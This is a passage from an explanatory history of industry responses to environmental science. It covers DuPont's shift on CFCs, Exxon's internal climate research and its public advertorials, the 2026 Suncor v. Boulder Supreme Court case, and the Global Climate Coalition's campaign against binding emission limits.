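The political scientist Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, doubts that the science forced the decision. He argues that the panel had not proved the link between CFCs and global ozone loss, and that its findings did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most companies that used CFCs did. He is right that the panel had not proved this link for the northern losses. But DuPont, unlike those companies, had promised to stop production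 if reputable evidence showed a hazard. The trade association had also said in 1981 that rules could wait until the theory was firm or ozone had measurably declined. By March 1988, a panel that included a DuPont scientist had reported a decline and attributed the worst of it to chlorine.

That scientist was McFarland, the panel's only member from industry. Heckert denied the need for big cuts while one of his employees was helping to complete the study that changed the company's position. McFarland may have kept the panel's unpublished work to himself, but the company cannot have been completely surprised by the findings.

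Maxwell and Briscoe find that DuPont had other motives that week. Its managers recognized that governments would now tighten the timetable, and a vice president argued that rivals would renounce CFCs publicly if DuPont did not do so first. He wanted the company to get most of the credit. Bedsole may still have told the truth about the finances, because DuPont had worked through the commercial questions in 1986. Economists who model doubt campaigns predict that they can stop abruptly. DuPont reversed its public position in only three weeks, but its managers had been preparing for a world without CFCs for almost two years.

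### The commercial case

Maxwell and Briscoe give two business reasons for the 1986 decision. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, because the glut left by the spray can ban let large customers demand discounts. Substitutes were expected to be more profitable, because complicated manufacturing and the need to invest hundreds of millions of dollars would keep out small competitors. The projected price of the substitutes was 5 to 10 times that of the old compounds.

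Customers could afford a substitute that cost ten times as much as CFCs. Suppose a refrigerator needed one kilogram of CFCs for its cooling circuit and foam insulation. At the 1987 price of about $1.50 per kilogram, the substitute would add about $13.50 to an appliance that cost hundreds of dollars. But customers would not pay the extra voluntarily while CFCs remained on sale. Only governments could create a market for substitutes, and they had to do so in every major producing country, or foreign producers would undercut DuPont.

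Production limits could also make CFCs more profitable, because buyers would bid up the price of the restricted supply while the cost of making it stayed the same. In August 1988, the EPA estimated that producers could earn an extra $7.2 billion and proposed fees to recover it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall and that fees would slow work on alternatives. Congress later taxed some of the gain. The EPA made its estimate two years after DuPont changed its policy, so it doesn't show what DuPont's managers expected in 1986, but they would have understood that a freeze raises prices.

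Strict American rules became more likely in 1986, which helps explain why CFC makers dropped their resistance then. Profit alone cannot explain the timing. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, when DuPont published its findings on substitutes, but the company then stopped developing substitutes and fought regulation for six more years. In 1986, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and the agency had committed to deciding on new regulations by November 1987. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

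American CFC makers had reason to fear rules that applied only at home. They had already lost market share because of the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans, and Barnett listed preventing another unilateral program among the Alliance's founding goals. A treaty would bind European competitors too. It also turned out to be milder than the complete phase-out within ten years that the EPA wanted. DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years.

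The threat of American law therefore best explains why DuPont moved in 1986, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why it chose to support a treaty instead of continuing to oppose regulation. The evidence on ozone made the threat credible and also mattered inside the company, where Steed and McFarland's modeling persuaded senior managers to recommend a cap. These explanations reinforce one another, and DuPont's account is misleading mainly because it leaves the others out.

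DuPont was also taking a risk. Linden puts its earlier spending on substitutes at $15 million in the late 1970s, while Falkner puts it at about $70 million. The company revived the program in 1986 and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, without knowing which compounds would prove safe. Days after the phase-out announcement, Steed said that a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

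### Were expiring patents the reason?

A popular explanation is that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, gave this some support in 1990, when he said the industry had backed the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and the phase-out let companies sell newer, more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision, but they would be expected to say so whether or not it was true.

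Patent expiry cannot explain a decision made in 1986, and the dates are better evidence of this than the denial. Chemists developed the main CFCs around 1930, and American patents lasted 17 years at the time, so the basic patents had expired long before Molina and Rowland wrote their paper. Their expiry does help to explain why CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, which is the sensible part of Tolba's remark.

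Some opponents of regulation claimed that the chemical companies had invented the ozone threat to sell CFC replacements. Andersen and colleagues trace this claim to science skeptics. If it were true, DuPont would have spent twelve years fighting a theory it had made up, and lost a large share of its spray can business as a result.

### Why European producers were suspicious

The American announcements dismayed European manufacturers. They had watched DuPont oppose new rules for over a decade and then accept them while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. Many suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them.

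The evidence suggests that DuPont had no secret breakthrough in CFC substitutes. It had published its list of candidate substitutes in 1980 and promised in 1986 to share an updated assessment with the EPA and its customers. In March 1988 it still thought substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, and it had not finished safety tests on HFC-134a, its leading candidate. But the Europeans were right that DuPont expected to beat its competitors to market with substitutes if governments restricted CFCs. In 1989 the company said it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, several months before Britain's ICI.

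European producers also had more to lose from a limit, because they still sold CFCs for spray cans. Their trade body reluctantly accepted limits on world production in principle, but only at levels that allowed further growth. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. ICI, whose government was similarly reluctant, was slow to accept the science even after that. DuPont was suspicious of its European competitors in turn, and its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not favor them.

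### What the split changed

Falkner credits DuPont with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front in 1986. Until then, chemical companies had told governments that CFCs were indispensable. DuPont, which knew the most about making substitutes and had the most to lose, estimated that they would take five years. This estimate lowered the cost that governments expected, C in the inequality p × H > C, and other producers could no longer plausibly claim that replacements were impossible.

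In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen producers from several countries started joint programs to test the toxicity and environmental effects of CFC alternatives, while competing to develop them. An ICI executive played down DuPont's phase-out announcement, saying it had long been clear that the main CFCs would eventually disappear.

Germany's largest producer, Hoechst, endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and four months later set a target of 1995. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 percent of its sales, and environmental groups were campaigning against the company. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. In June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. Growing evidence of ozone loss contributed to this, so no one can say how much of the change came from the companies alone.

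DuPont's allies among refrigerator and car makers had joined the Alliance to protect their supply of CFCs, and the phase-out left them worried about how to service billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment. DuPont also lost much of the market it had hoped to supply with a new solvent, because electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip the cleaning altogether. World consumption of CFC-113, the solvent they had used, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

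### From uncertainty to urgency

By 1991, DuPont was warning about the risks of delay. Its executives cited new measurements from an American expedition to the Arctic and encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the CFC phase-out. That October the company moved up its own deadline for ending CFC production to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). President George H. W. Bush later set an American deadline of the end of 1995.

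In January 1990, DuPont testified that moving the phase-out to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. Less than two years later, DuPont adopted nearly the same date. New evidence of faster ozone loss had appeared by then, but DuPont had also built factories to make substitutes, and a company with a replacement to sell gains from an earlier ban on the old product.

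DuPont was more cautious about rules that affected the replacements. Many of these were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still carry some chlorine to the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do because their hydrogen makes them break down more easily in the lower atmosphere. By 1988 scientists were warning that the most common one, HCFC-22, might soon become unacceptable. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, it told Congress in 1990 to be skeptical of claims that other technologies were ready. It also argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment, leaving customers dependent on CFCs for longer.

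DuPont's argument for HCFCs had some merit. They do a small fraction of the damage CFCs do, so they were an improvement if the realistic alternative was more CFCs, and refrigeration companies did not yet have an easy replacement. But DuPont was again telling legislators to hold off regulating a product it sold because alternatives were not ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990 and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The next year, DuPont accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs while defending others, such as HCFC-123, which has less than 2 percent of CFC-12's capacity to destroy ozone.

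ICI had committed more heavily to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, and European governments, apart from France, began pushing for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. But kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a warms the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs as well.

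## What did oil companies know about global warming, and what did they tell the public?

DuPont attacked the ozone theory in public, but little in its record suggests that its managers privately believed it. There is more evidence of what Exxon knew. Its scientists were studying the warming effect of carbon dioxide by the late 1970s, and in 2015 journalists published memos in which the scientists had warned managers about it. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, which says its critics quote the memos selectively.

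### What Exxon's scientists told their managers

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph by the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell in which carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1979 an internal Exxon study described the most widely held theory, which was that fossil fuels were raising the level of carbon dioxide, that this would warm the Earth's surface, and that the current trend in fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050."

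In 1982 Exxon's research company prepared a briefing that circulated widely among managers. Its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It also mentioned that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about 5 meters and flood Florida and Washington, D.C.

The same scientists stressed what they didn't know. The 1979 study called climate models very uncertain because scientists poorly understood how carbon moves between the air, land and ocean. The 1982 document stated that there was no unambiguous evidence the Earth was already warming, and that scientists were unlikely to detect a trend before 1995. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes both the findings and the uncertainties in these documents.

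The physics implied future warming, even though the warming so far was too small to distinguish from natural variation. Chemists in 1975 similarly expected ozone losses that they could not yet measure. In ten internal reports and one published paper between 1979 and 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect on the climate.

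### How accurate were the projections?

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes and climate physicist Stefan Rahmstorf compared the company's forecasts with what happened. Oreskes also co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*. The researchers examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014. Only 12 of these, seven internal memos and five published papers, contained both a projection of temperature over time and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. They held 16 projections in total, because some gave separate curves for high, middle and low emissions.

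The team digitized each curve, then fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the observed ones, from the projection's publication year to 2019 or the last year it covered. They compared the slopes of the two lines in degrees per decade. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero.

A projection can pass this test by luck, for example if it assumes too much carbon dioxide and too weak a response to it. The team therefore also compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square meter:

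implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A curve that shows 1°C of warming for 1.85 watts of forcing implies 2°C for each doubling.

On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) passed when the team counted every emissions curve separately, and 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed when it counted each graph or table once. On the second test, 75 percent passed under either count. The reported range of 63 to 83 percent therefore comes from different ways of scoring the same forecasts, not a margin of error.

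Vague forecasts also pass more easily, because wide error bars are more likely to overlap the observations. Both of the graphs or tables that failed the first test lacked error bars. For this reason the team also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. For example, if the planet warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model predicts 0.24°C, the model is off by 0.04°C and the no-warming forecast by 0.20°C, so the model scores 80 percent.

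The 16 projections had an average score of 67 percent. Eighteen academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 69 percent on the same scale. This comparison matters more than the raw score, because the scores are measured against a forecast of "no change", which is easy to beat in a period of steady warming. Exxon's earliest projection scored only 22 percent because it predicted too much warming.

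In a 1985 paper by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, the middle scenario scored 99 percent against observed warming, but the high-emissions scenario scored only 28 percent. After adjustment for forcing, both scored about 90 percent. The climate model was good, and most of the error in the high scenario came from overestimating emissions.

On average, the company's projections implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, close to the academic and government average of 0.19 ± 0.03°C. The 0.04 margin is the uncertainty in the average, and individual projections varied more widely. Supran and colleagues report that company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

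The similarity to academic results isn't surprising, since outside researchers had a part in 15 of the 16 projections. Four were their own work, which company scientists merely reproduced, and 11 came from models that Exxon's scientists developed with academic coauthors. Exxon's scientists produced only the 1982 projection on their own, and it narrowly failed the accuracy test, although its skill score was 82 percent.

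Hindsight can also make these results look stronger than they are. A 1982 forecast came true, but that does not mean managers had good reason to be sure of it at the time. Their scientists had told them that warming was likely and that its size was uncertain. What the companies later told the public should be compared with that knowledge.

### What newspaper readers saw

According to an internal Exxon memo from 1988, the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The memo reads much like the tobacco memos. But Exxon's scientists also emphasized uncertainty, so the memo alone cannot show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

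Supran and Oreskes analyzed 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials," paid advertisements in the style of editorials, that Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran on the opinion page of the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. One of the two researchers read every document and coded whether it accepted or doubted that warming is real and that humans are the main cause. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36 of the 187 documents, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of the sample.

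Since doubt was reasonable in the early years, they did not count doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about human causes in documents from 1995 or earlier. The IPCC had reached conclusions on warming in 1990 and on human causes in 1995. The table gives the results as percentages of the documents that took a position.

| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
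|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

In 81 percent of the advertorials that took a position, the companies expressed doubt. Nine of these appeared in 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. In one, Mobil called climate science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" and asked governments not to rush into a decision. It said scientists could not predict with certainty "if temperatures will increase, by how much and where changes will occur."

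That sentence mixes three questions. Scientists could not say where changes would occur, and their estimates of how much the planet would warm covered a wide range. There was much less doubt that it would warm, and two years earlier the IPCC had reported a human influence on the climate. The words "with certainty" keep the sentence literally true, but they also set the same impossible standard that Freudenburg and his colleagues described in other disputes.

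The 80 percent figure for internal documents depends on the allowance for early doubt. Without it, 61 percent of internal documents both accepted and doubted human-caused warming, 17 percent only accepted it and 22 percent only doubted it. It is fairer to say that Exxon's scientists discussed both the danger and the uncertainty, while the advertisements presented mostly the uncertainty.

The contrast between the internal documents and the advertorials was weaker on whether warming would be harmful. Of the internal documents that took a position, only 35 percent accepted without qualification that it would be, and 47 percent were mixed. In 62 percent of the advertorials that took a position, the companies expressed only doubt. One from 1995 was titled "The sky is not falling."

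Some advertisements also misused evidence. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran one called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called this use "very misleading," because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

### ExxonMobil's objections to the study

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment on the 2017 study, objecting that it covered less than 3 percent of the companies' advertorials in the *Times* and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil. He also cited a critical review that he said Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor at Cleveland State University, had written at ExxonMobil's request. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that the company had hired her, and that it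 had commissioned the review to defend itself against lawsuits.

Neuendorf could be right even though she was paid for her review. The reply is mostly about who paid for it and where it appeared, with little about her specific criticisms. Supran and Oreskes disclosed relevant ties of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard had supported their original study. Supran and Oreskes had accepted fees for speaking and writing about it, and they later advised on some of the lawsuits.

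Swarup's complaint about coverage was weak as stated, because most advertorials had nothing to do with climate. But the first study had missed some that did. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) collected 1,448 advertisements from newspaper archives and found 61 that took a position on human-caused warming. Of those from 1989 to 2004, 72 percent expressed doubt, compared with 81 percent in the first study. Across all years, 51 percent did.

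Supran and Oreskes consider their conclusion stronger with the larger sample, which still showed a contrast between the advertisements and the papers and internal documents. But the first estimate of how often the advertisements expressed doubt was somewhat too high. The later advertisements that accepted the problem mostly did so indirectly, by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. From 2005 on, none stated outright that humans were causing climate change.

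Swarup's point that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies deserves more weight. Exxon did most of the early research, and Mobil ran the advertorials that appeared before the two merged. Comparing one company's memos with the other's advertisements cannot show that either said one thing in private and another in public.

The reply cites a 1983 Mobil status report to show what Mobil itself knew. The report noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" about how severe the effects would be, but it also said that doubled carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that the government might restrict fossil fuels if the public became alarmed. Mobil therefore knew of the theory and of the threat to its business, although a single status report is weaker evidence than Exxon's years of research. A 1995 primer that Mobil helped write for an industry coalition also rejected contrarian scientists'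 arguments.

Exxon also cast doubt in its own name. Its 1996 publication *Global Warming: Who's Right?* called the idea that fossil fuels affect the climate an "unproven theory."

The comparison is cleanest after the merger, when the same company published both the science and the advertisements. Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, helped write the IPCC's 2001 report, which concluded that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In a press release the same year, ExxonMobil said there was "no consensus about long-term climate trends and what causes them."

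### Testing the company's defense

ExxonMobil says it never suppressed its research, and it lists more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists since 1983. It says journalists "deliberately cherry-picked" from its documents, and it published some of the documents and challenged readers to judge for themselves. It also says its researchers recognized that climate science was still developing, and that their work mirrored what scientists elsewhere understood.

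The evidence supports the argument that Exxon did not hide its climate research. Its scientists published their findings, worked with academics and contributed to IPCC reports. Supran and Oreskes agree, and say the issue is how the company communicated. Exxon also did not conceal the discovery of global warming, since academic scientists had reached similar conclusions and anyone could read their papers.

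The charge of cherry-picking is a weaker defense for Exxon once someone has coded all the available documents, but those documents may not be representative. Journalists obtained most of the internal documents and the company released many of the same ones, and neither had any reason to choose a balanced sample. All but two of the 32 internal documents date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990, while most of the advertisements expressing doubt came later. The internal documents therefore provide a lot of evidence about what Exxon's scientists thought in 1982, but very little about what its executives thought in 1997.

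The third argument both helps and hurts ExxonMobil. If the company knew only what other scientists knew, it kept no secret knowledge from governments. Officials negotiating at Kyoto had the IPCC's reports and their own advisers. But the 2023 finding that the company's projections were as good as those of academics means that it cannot plead ignorance. By the late 1990s, a company that kept up with the science knew that most specialists accepted a human influence on the climate.

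Exxon's executives might still have sincerely disagreed with their own scientists. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuel use had led to any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent." In 2015 Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C in average temperature, but Tillerson may have meant effects such as rainfall, which are harder to predict.

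An executive may sincerely doubt a scientific consensus, but sincerity is a weaker excuse for misstating what other scientists thought, especially when his own staff helped to document the consensus. Raymond said in 1997 that some of the people then warning about global warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14 percent of peer-reviewed papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling, according to research that Supran and colleagues cite, and Black had told Exxon's managers to expect warming.

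Judged by the three marks of a doubt campaign, the company clearly paid for the advertisements and openly wanted governments to delay. It told the public that scientists were more divided than its own scientists' published work indicated. The missing evidence is about intent, namely who approved the advertisements and what they had read.

### How many other companies knew?

Researchers have since found early warnings elsewhere in the industry. The historian Benjamin Franta found that the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the American oil and gas industry, was aware of possible warming in the 1950s. The institute could have warned many companies at once. A 2021 study by Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Franta examined how the French oil company Total had responded to global warming since 1971, and Franta has also written about warnings inside Shell in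 the 1980s. Other researchers and journalists found that people in the coal industry were aware of global warming by the 1960s, as were people at electric utilities, General Motors and Ford by the 1970s.

Supran and colleagues list these findings as background to their study of Exxon. In such lists, "aware" can mean that a company ran its own climate models or that someone there once heard a speech. Few scientists had studied global warming in the 1950s, and a company that did nothing about a warning then was behaving much like everyone else. Early awareness is evidence against a company only if, after the science had grown firmer, the company told the public that the risk was doubtful.

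Nobody has scored the forecasts of these other companies. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil because its climate research was well documented, it had the largest public collection of projections, and it had actively challenged climate science. Those reasons make sense for a case study, but they also make Exxon a poor guide to the typical firm. Exxon's research program, which the company cites in its defense, is also the strongest evidence that it knew better, whereas an electric utility with no climate scientists could more plausibly say that it had been confused.

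### What the lawsuits must prove

Cities, counties and states across the United States have sued ExxonMobil and other fossil fuel companies. In one of the oldest of these suits, filed in 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, allege that ExxonMobil and Suncor knowingly contributed to climate change while misleading the public, and they want the companies to pay for the local damage. Their claims include nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and consumer deception (Jones, 2026, *Climate Damage Lawsuits Reach Supreme Court*).

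The exact requirements vary by claim, but under the deception theory, Boulder has to show that the companies knowingly made misleading statements. It also has to argue that people would have burned less fossil fuel if the companies had been candid, and that the extra emissions harmed Boulder.

The studies by Supran and his colleagues are evidence about the start of this chain for ExxonMobil. They don't cover Suncor or measure whether the advertisements changed how much fuel people bought, which is the hardest link to prove. Even if a court found that misleading statements had raised the world's fossil fuel use by 2 percent for 20 years, the companies could argue that they owed money only for the small amount of warming from that extra fuel, much of which other firms' customers would have burned. Claims based on the sale of the fuel itself avoid part of this problem but look more like an attempt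 to regulate emissions.

### Suncor v. Boulder

That distinction is central to *Suncor v. Boulder*, which the US Supreme Court heard on October 5, 2026. The justices are considering whether federal law blocks such suits, not whether the companies deceived anyone. ExxonMobil and Suncor argue that the Constitution's structure leaves interstate pollution to federal law, and that the Clean Air Act also overrides state claims. The Trump administration supports them.

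Boulder argues that it is suing over deception, and that emissions are only how the harm occurred. The Clean Air Act regulates emissions, not marketing, as former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency told the court. Drugmand (2026) notes in *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court* that the administration has also repealed federal limits on greenhouse gases, arguing that the same law gives the agency no power to set them. If both positions prevail, neither federal regulators nor state courts would have a role.

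At the argument, Justice Elena Kagan asked the companies what text or precedent supported their constitutional theory. She also compared Boulder's deception claims to cases against tobacco and opioid makers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and said Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Several justices, including Clarence Thomas, asked whether the court could hear the case yet, since it normally reviews state cases only after a final judgment and Boulder's has not reached trial. This account comes from Drugmand (2026), *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns stock in ConocoPhillips, did not take part, so the eight remaining justices could split evenly.

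The decision matters for the historical record because of discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Much of what the public knows about the tobacco companies' private views came from lawsuits. For ExxonMobil, discovery could fill the gap in internal documents after 1990. Relevant documents would include drafts of the advertisements, comments from the scientists who reviewed them and the executives' briefing papers. These could hurt the company or show that its executives honestly believed what they published.

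According to the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports the suits, the Supreme Court's ruling will decide whether Boulder's case can move toward discovery and trial (*Supreme Court justices question Big Oil's bid to escape climate deception lawsuits*, 2026). A broad win for the companies would probably end the case, along with most of the more than two dozen similar ones. If the court decides it lacks jurisdiction, the case would return to Colorado's courts. A tie would leave in place the state ruling that the companies appealed. The court had not ruled as of October 7, 2026, two days after the argument.

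## How did the Global Climate Coalition fight binding emission limits?

Exxon and Mobil also fought limits on carbon emissions through the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included electric utilities, coal companies and car makers. The coalition operated from 1989 until the start of 2002 and was the first and largest American industry coalition to oppose action on climate change. It fought binding limits, which are cuts that a law or treaty requires a country to make.

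The most thorough history of the coalition is the sociologist Robert Brulle's *Advocating inaction* (2022). It draws on academic and campaigners' accounts, 842 press mentions, the coalition's tax filings, its eighteen testimonies to Congress, the archives of the National Association of Manufacturers and four interview transcripts. It also uses the internal documents behind *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report by the Climate Investigations Center, a watchdog group. The coalition and IPCC officials Brulle interviewed spoke anonymously, so other historians cannot check what they said. He found little about how the coalition's committees worked or who held power in it.

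### Members and money

The National Association of Manufacturers, which lobbies for American industry, started the coalition in June 1989 as a project of its air quality task force. Sixteen organizations met monthly. By late July the coalition listed 43 members, and it peaked at 79 in June 1991.

Two events explain the coalition's timing. In the summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen gave testimony to Congress about global warming that industry considered "very alarmist." The Montreal Protocol had also just forced chemical companies to cut CFC production. Brulle writes that companies designed the coalition to act early enough to avoid similar mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. He cites a later researcher's conference paper for this, not a document by the founders, but the circumstances are consistent with his claim. DuPont joined the coalition, and a DuPont employee, W. Ross Stevens,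 gave its first testimony to Congress, on July 27, 1989.

Oil companies were a minority of the members. By Brulle's count, utilities made up about 22 percent of the membership on average, and coal, steel and railroad companies another 22 percent. Oil and gas made up 15 percent, and chemicals and transportation 12 percent each. The Climate Investigations Center attributes 57 percent of the membership to coal, oil and gas interests, but it includes utilities in that group. Brulle's figures for utilities, coal and oil add up to a similar total, about 60 percent.

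Counting members also understates the oil industry's role, because the American Petroleum Institute was a single member that represented all the major oil companies. The coalition's first chairman came from Phillips Petroleum. William O'Keefe of the petroleum institute took over the coalition's operating committee in 1994 and later ran the organization.

Members funded the coalition through dues, which in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. Its income rose from just over $400,000 that year to $1.7 million in 1997, and its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 came to $8.3 million, or about $1 million a year. Total spending was higher, because the manufacturers' association had supported the coalition before 1994 and members paid for some projects separately. Members also gave more than $63 million to politicians between 1989 and 1999, but that money shouldn't be counted in the total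 because car makers, railroads and utilities have many reasons to donate.

### Three arguments

Throughout its existence, the coalition argued against mandatory cuts by saying that the science was too uncertain to act on, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that any agreement should include developing countries. Its witnesses had presented all three arguments to Congress by September 1990.

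Together these arguments addressed every term in the inequality p × H > C. Doubt about the science lowers p, a high cost estimate raises C, and leaving out developing countries lowers H. A senator who accepted the science could still vote against a treaty because of its cost or, if the cost seemed bearable, because the treaty seemed unfair.

The Global Climate Coalition's handout *The Challenge to Policymakers* summarizes the scientific argument. It objects that predictions of warming came from computer models "that will not be verifiable for another decade." The handout is undated, but it mentions satellites launched almost 15 years earlier, which places it in about 1993. In 1981, CFC makers had made a similar case for waiting.

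The argument about developing countries had more merit. Their emissions were growing quickly, and a treaty without them could not stop warming. But industrialized countries had produced most of the extra carbon dioxide already in the air and could better afford to cut emissions. Sincere people disagreed about how to weigh these facts. Brulle thinks the coalition used the argument tactically, demanding that poor countries cut at the same time as rich ones because it knew they would refuse. His source is a memoir by Jeremy Leggett, who campaigned for Greenpeace at the negotiations, so this account of the coalition's motives comes from an opponent.

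### Rio and the voluntary plan

Only recognized nonprofit organizations could take part in the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The coalition therefore separated from the manufacturers' association in late 1991, wrote its own bylaws, and set up a board and seven specialized committees. Its executive director, John Shlaes, came from the Edison Electric Institute, the electric utilities' trade association.

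At Rio the coalition handed out a video called *The Greening of Planet Earth*, which presented extra carbon dioxide as a way to grow more food. The Western Fuels Association, a coal group, had paid $250,000 for it, and the coalition sent it to more than 1,000 journalists, according to an article by David Helvarg that the Global Policy Forum republished. Extra carbon dioxide helps many crops grow, but heat and drought can cancel the benefit.

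The American government would not accept binding emission cuts, and the climate convention that countries signed at Rio contained none. The coalition then urged the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so on October 7, 1992. The endorsement shows that the coalition's members could accept a climate treaty, and even its premise that warming was a problem, as long as it did not oblige anyone to burn less fuel.

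Under the convention, the new Clinton administration had to produce a national plan in 1993. The coalition wanted the plan to rely on voluntary measures, and it hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had led the pesticide industry's response to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about the damage pesticides did. According to the firm's promotional sheet, reproduced in Climate Files' *One pager from E. Bruce Harrison’s PR company, undated*, it told reporters and editors that the evidence for warming did not justify drastic action and that, "regardless of science," governments should weigh the economic costs.

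The plan released in October 1993 was entirely voluntary. The coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role." Harrison's firm claimed that the coalition had influenced the decision and that it had "turned the tide" of press coverage. The firm was looking for clients and the coalition was collecting dues, so both had reason to exaggerate. Their claims are good evidence of their aims but much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

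### Berlin and a change of emphasis

Shortly before the convention's member countries met in Berlin in April 1995, the coalition released *Changing Weather*, a report by the forecasting company AccuWeather. *Changing Weather* concluded that the slight warming of the past century fell within natural variation, and the coalition also used it to argue that severe weather had not increased. Climate scientists rejected the report, and the government's National Climatic Data Center had published a report that contradicted it.

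The coalition sent 25 delegates to Berlin, but governments adopted the "Berlin Mandate", agreeing to negotiate numerical limits on industrialized countries' emissions by the end of 1997. The coalition had been formed to prevent such an agreement. The mandate also exempted developing countries from any new commitments, which strengthened the coalition's fairness argument because the exemption was now official.

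On July 11, 1995, the Global Climate Coalition's board received the *Communications Program* (1995), a plan from its communications committee and Harrison's firm. It covered fifteen months and cost $630,000, of which $430,000 had gone to the period through Berlin. The seven donors included the petroleum institute, the mining association, the car makers, the Southern Company and the coalition itself. The plan listed 115 articles that had mentioned the coalition, along with press briefings and reports for talk radio.

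Until then, the program had concentrated on teaching reporters about scientific uncertainty. The planners now thought economic consequences were "likely to attract more attention than statements about scientific uncertainties," especially if "people on Main Street" could see what was at stake. They kept science among their messages, after economics and a new theme of sovereignty, which meant resisting energy policy made by United Nations officials.

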